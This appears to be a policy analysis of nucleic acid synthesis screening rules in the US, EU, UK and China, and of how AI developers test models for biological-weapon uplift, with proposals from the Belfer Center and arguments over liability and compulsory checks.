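The replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter. According to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems itself, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New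 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on Congress funding it. The policy also applies only to people who take federal research funds. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

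Two bills would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to check orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a merged version early in the next session. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both.

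### Britain, the European Union and China

| | Main rule on DNA orders | Is it binding? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Only on buyers with federal life science funding | Loss of funding, once the policy is fully in force |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | No | None |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | It would bind every company that makes or sells DNA in the EU | Audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of global revenue, if the Act passes |
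| China | No national screening rule | No | None by the state; large makers follow the industry's code |

Zakaria and colleagues place the EU among the "adopters" of screening, but its law is still a proposal, which Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt in 2027. As of December 2026, none of the four enforces a general legal duty to check DNA orders. Older laws do apply to some orders. In the United States, a company that ships certain dangerous sequences to an unauthorised buyer may break the rules on controlled pathogens or exports, whether or not it has promised to check its orders.

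China has a strict Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. It bars individuals from buying equipment and biological materials on a controlled list, and requires organisations to register their purchases. But the government has not introduced a national requirement to screen DNA orders. BGI and Tsingke, two of the largest Chinese DNA makers, joined the international consortium and say they screen to its standards.

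Foreign customers may be a bigger reason for this than Beijing. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a supplier that wants American grant money has to meet American standards wherever it is based. They argue that this could spread screening without a treaty. But Washington may undermine the incentive. If it puts BGI on its BIOSECURE Act list, the company will lose federal business however carefully it checks its orders.

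### When an AI company decides a model is dangerous

AI developers write their own thresholds for biological risk and test new models against them. OpenAI's threshold for "high" capability is roughly that a model could give real help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. Anthropic uses a similar test. Companies set examination questions, ask specialists to probe the model, and run "uplift" trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet:

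uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, about 2.5 times the 25 per cent scored by those without it. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards but could no longer rule that out, so it released Opus 4 with those safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous biological answers. The next month, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would reach the level of biological capability it classes as "high".

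War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists at solving written problems about laboratory work. Doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since then. Companies therefore have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how much a new model would help in a real laboratory.

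Vaccine researchers ask many of the questions an attacker might, and a strict classifier blocks both groups. An AI company that sets its classifier loosely therefore keeps more scientific customers, as does a DNA maker that screens orders carelessly. OpenAI states in its safety framework that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

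### What outside testers see, and what the law requires

Government testers at CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain examine some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Private specialists also help with testing, including SecureBio, a non-profit that helped write the virology test. The public usually gets a report with scores and a conclusion but without the full questions and answers, which might help an attacker. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means most outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge whether the company set the right threshold.

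No US federal law requires AI developers to test their models for biological risk. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it could exclude a model that was dangerous only in biology. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, though each company chooses its own risk threshold.

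The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons among them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 31 risks in China's official test for chatbots are mainly political, commercial and personal. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 does warn that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it carries no penalties.

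### The Belfer Center's proposals

In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience*, a long study of these risks led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that threatening punishment and trying to keep technology from attackers are no longer enough, because abilities that only state programmes once had are spreading to many more people. They want the United States to make an attack less worthwhile by detecting outbreaks early, tracing their source and producing treatments quickly.

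They also want to make the companies' checks compulsory. DNA makers would have to check every customer and judge sequences by what they do, as well as by whether they appear on a list. Developers of advanced AI models would have to test for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents, and CAISI or a similar body would set the standards. Companies that accepted independent audits could get tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

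Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would apply the AI rules to systems above set levels of computing power and biological ability. Computing power is a poor guide to biological ability, because specialised biological models can be small and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. The rules would therefore have to rely mainly on the test of ability, which is harder to define.

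### Objections to compulsory checks

Epstein and colleagues report that some researchers think compulsory screening would be mostly symbolic, because universities and funding agencies already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Others argue that making a pathogen takes practical skill that nobody can buy or download. The Active Site trial gives that argument some support, but a check that stops only a few capable people may still be worth having, because a single success could start a pandemic.

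Companies have worried mainly about badly drafted rules. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to the crime. Many companies also complained that later guidance was unclear about which sequences counted as dangerous. An official list would help, but publishing it could give attackers ideas. In 2021 an industry group opposed a Maryland bill because the group preferred one federal rule to differing state rules.

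Many companies now want a federal law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that American DNA makers signed the June letter along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Careful DNA makers would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their cheaper rivals. AI companies can easily support the law because another industry would do the checking. These motives don't make the companies wrong, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may shape the rules to suit themselves. As a remedy, they suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services.

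### Who answers when a check fails

Under the new American policy, a scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose funding, and a false claim of compliance can lead to a fraud case. But a company that sells dangerous DNA to a private customer without checking may not have broken any screening rule. Victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a voluntary code is weak evidence of the legal standard. It is similarly uncertain whether an AI company would be liable if its model helped an attacker. In either case, the damage from a serious outbreak could far exceed what the company could pay.

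The legal protection proposed by the Belfer Center would make companies more willing to accept audits, but it would also leave victims with less compensation, as the American protection for vaccine makers did in 2020. The trade-off is reasonable only if the audits are demanding and the government compensates the injured. Otherwise, a company could pass a weak audit and then owe victims nothing when its safety check failed.

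A more coercive state could, in principle, enforce safety checks better, but only if its rulers want the checks to work, and nobody in such a system can compel the rulers to enforce them. China can close a company at short notice and imprison its managers, and it punished He Jiankui quickly once his experiment became public. But that punishment came after the harm, and the government has not used its powers to require checks on DNA orders. Outsiders also cannot see how well it enforces its Biosecurity Law. The Soviet Union had even more control over its laboratories and used it to hide an illegal weapons programme.

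Democracies have been very slow to act on their own advisers' recommendations. In December 2006 an American advisory board proposed requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. If the new policy keeps to its timetable, that requirement will have taken almost 21 years to introduce. Yet the strictest penalties for DNA makers are in a proposal from the EU, whose members are democracies. Companies and researchers can contest the proposal publicly before it becomes law.
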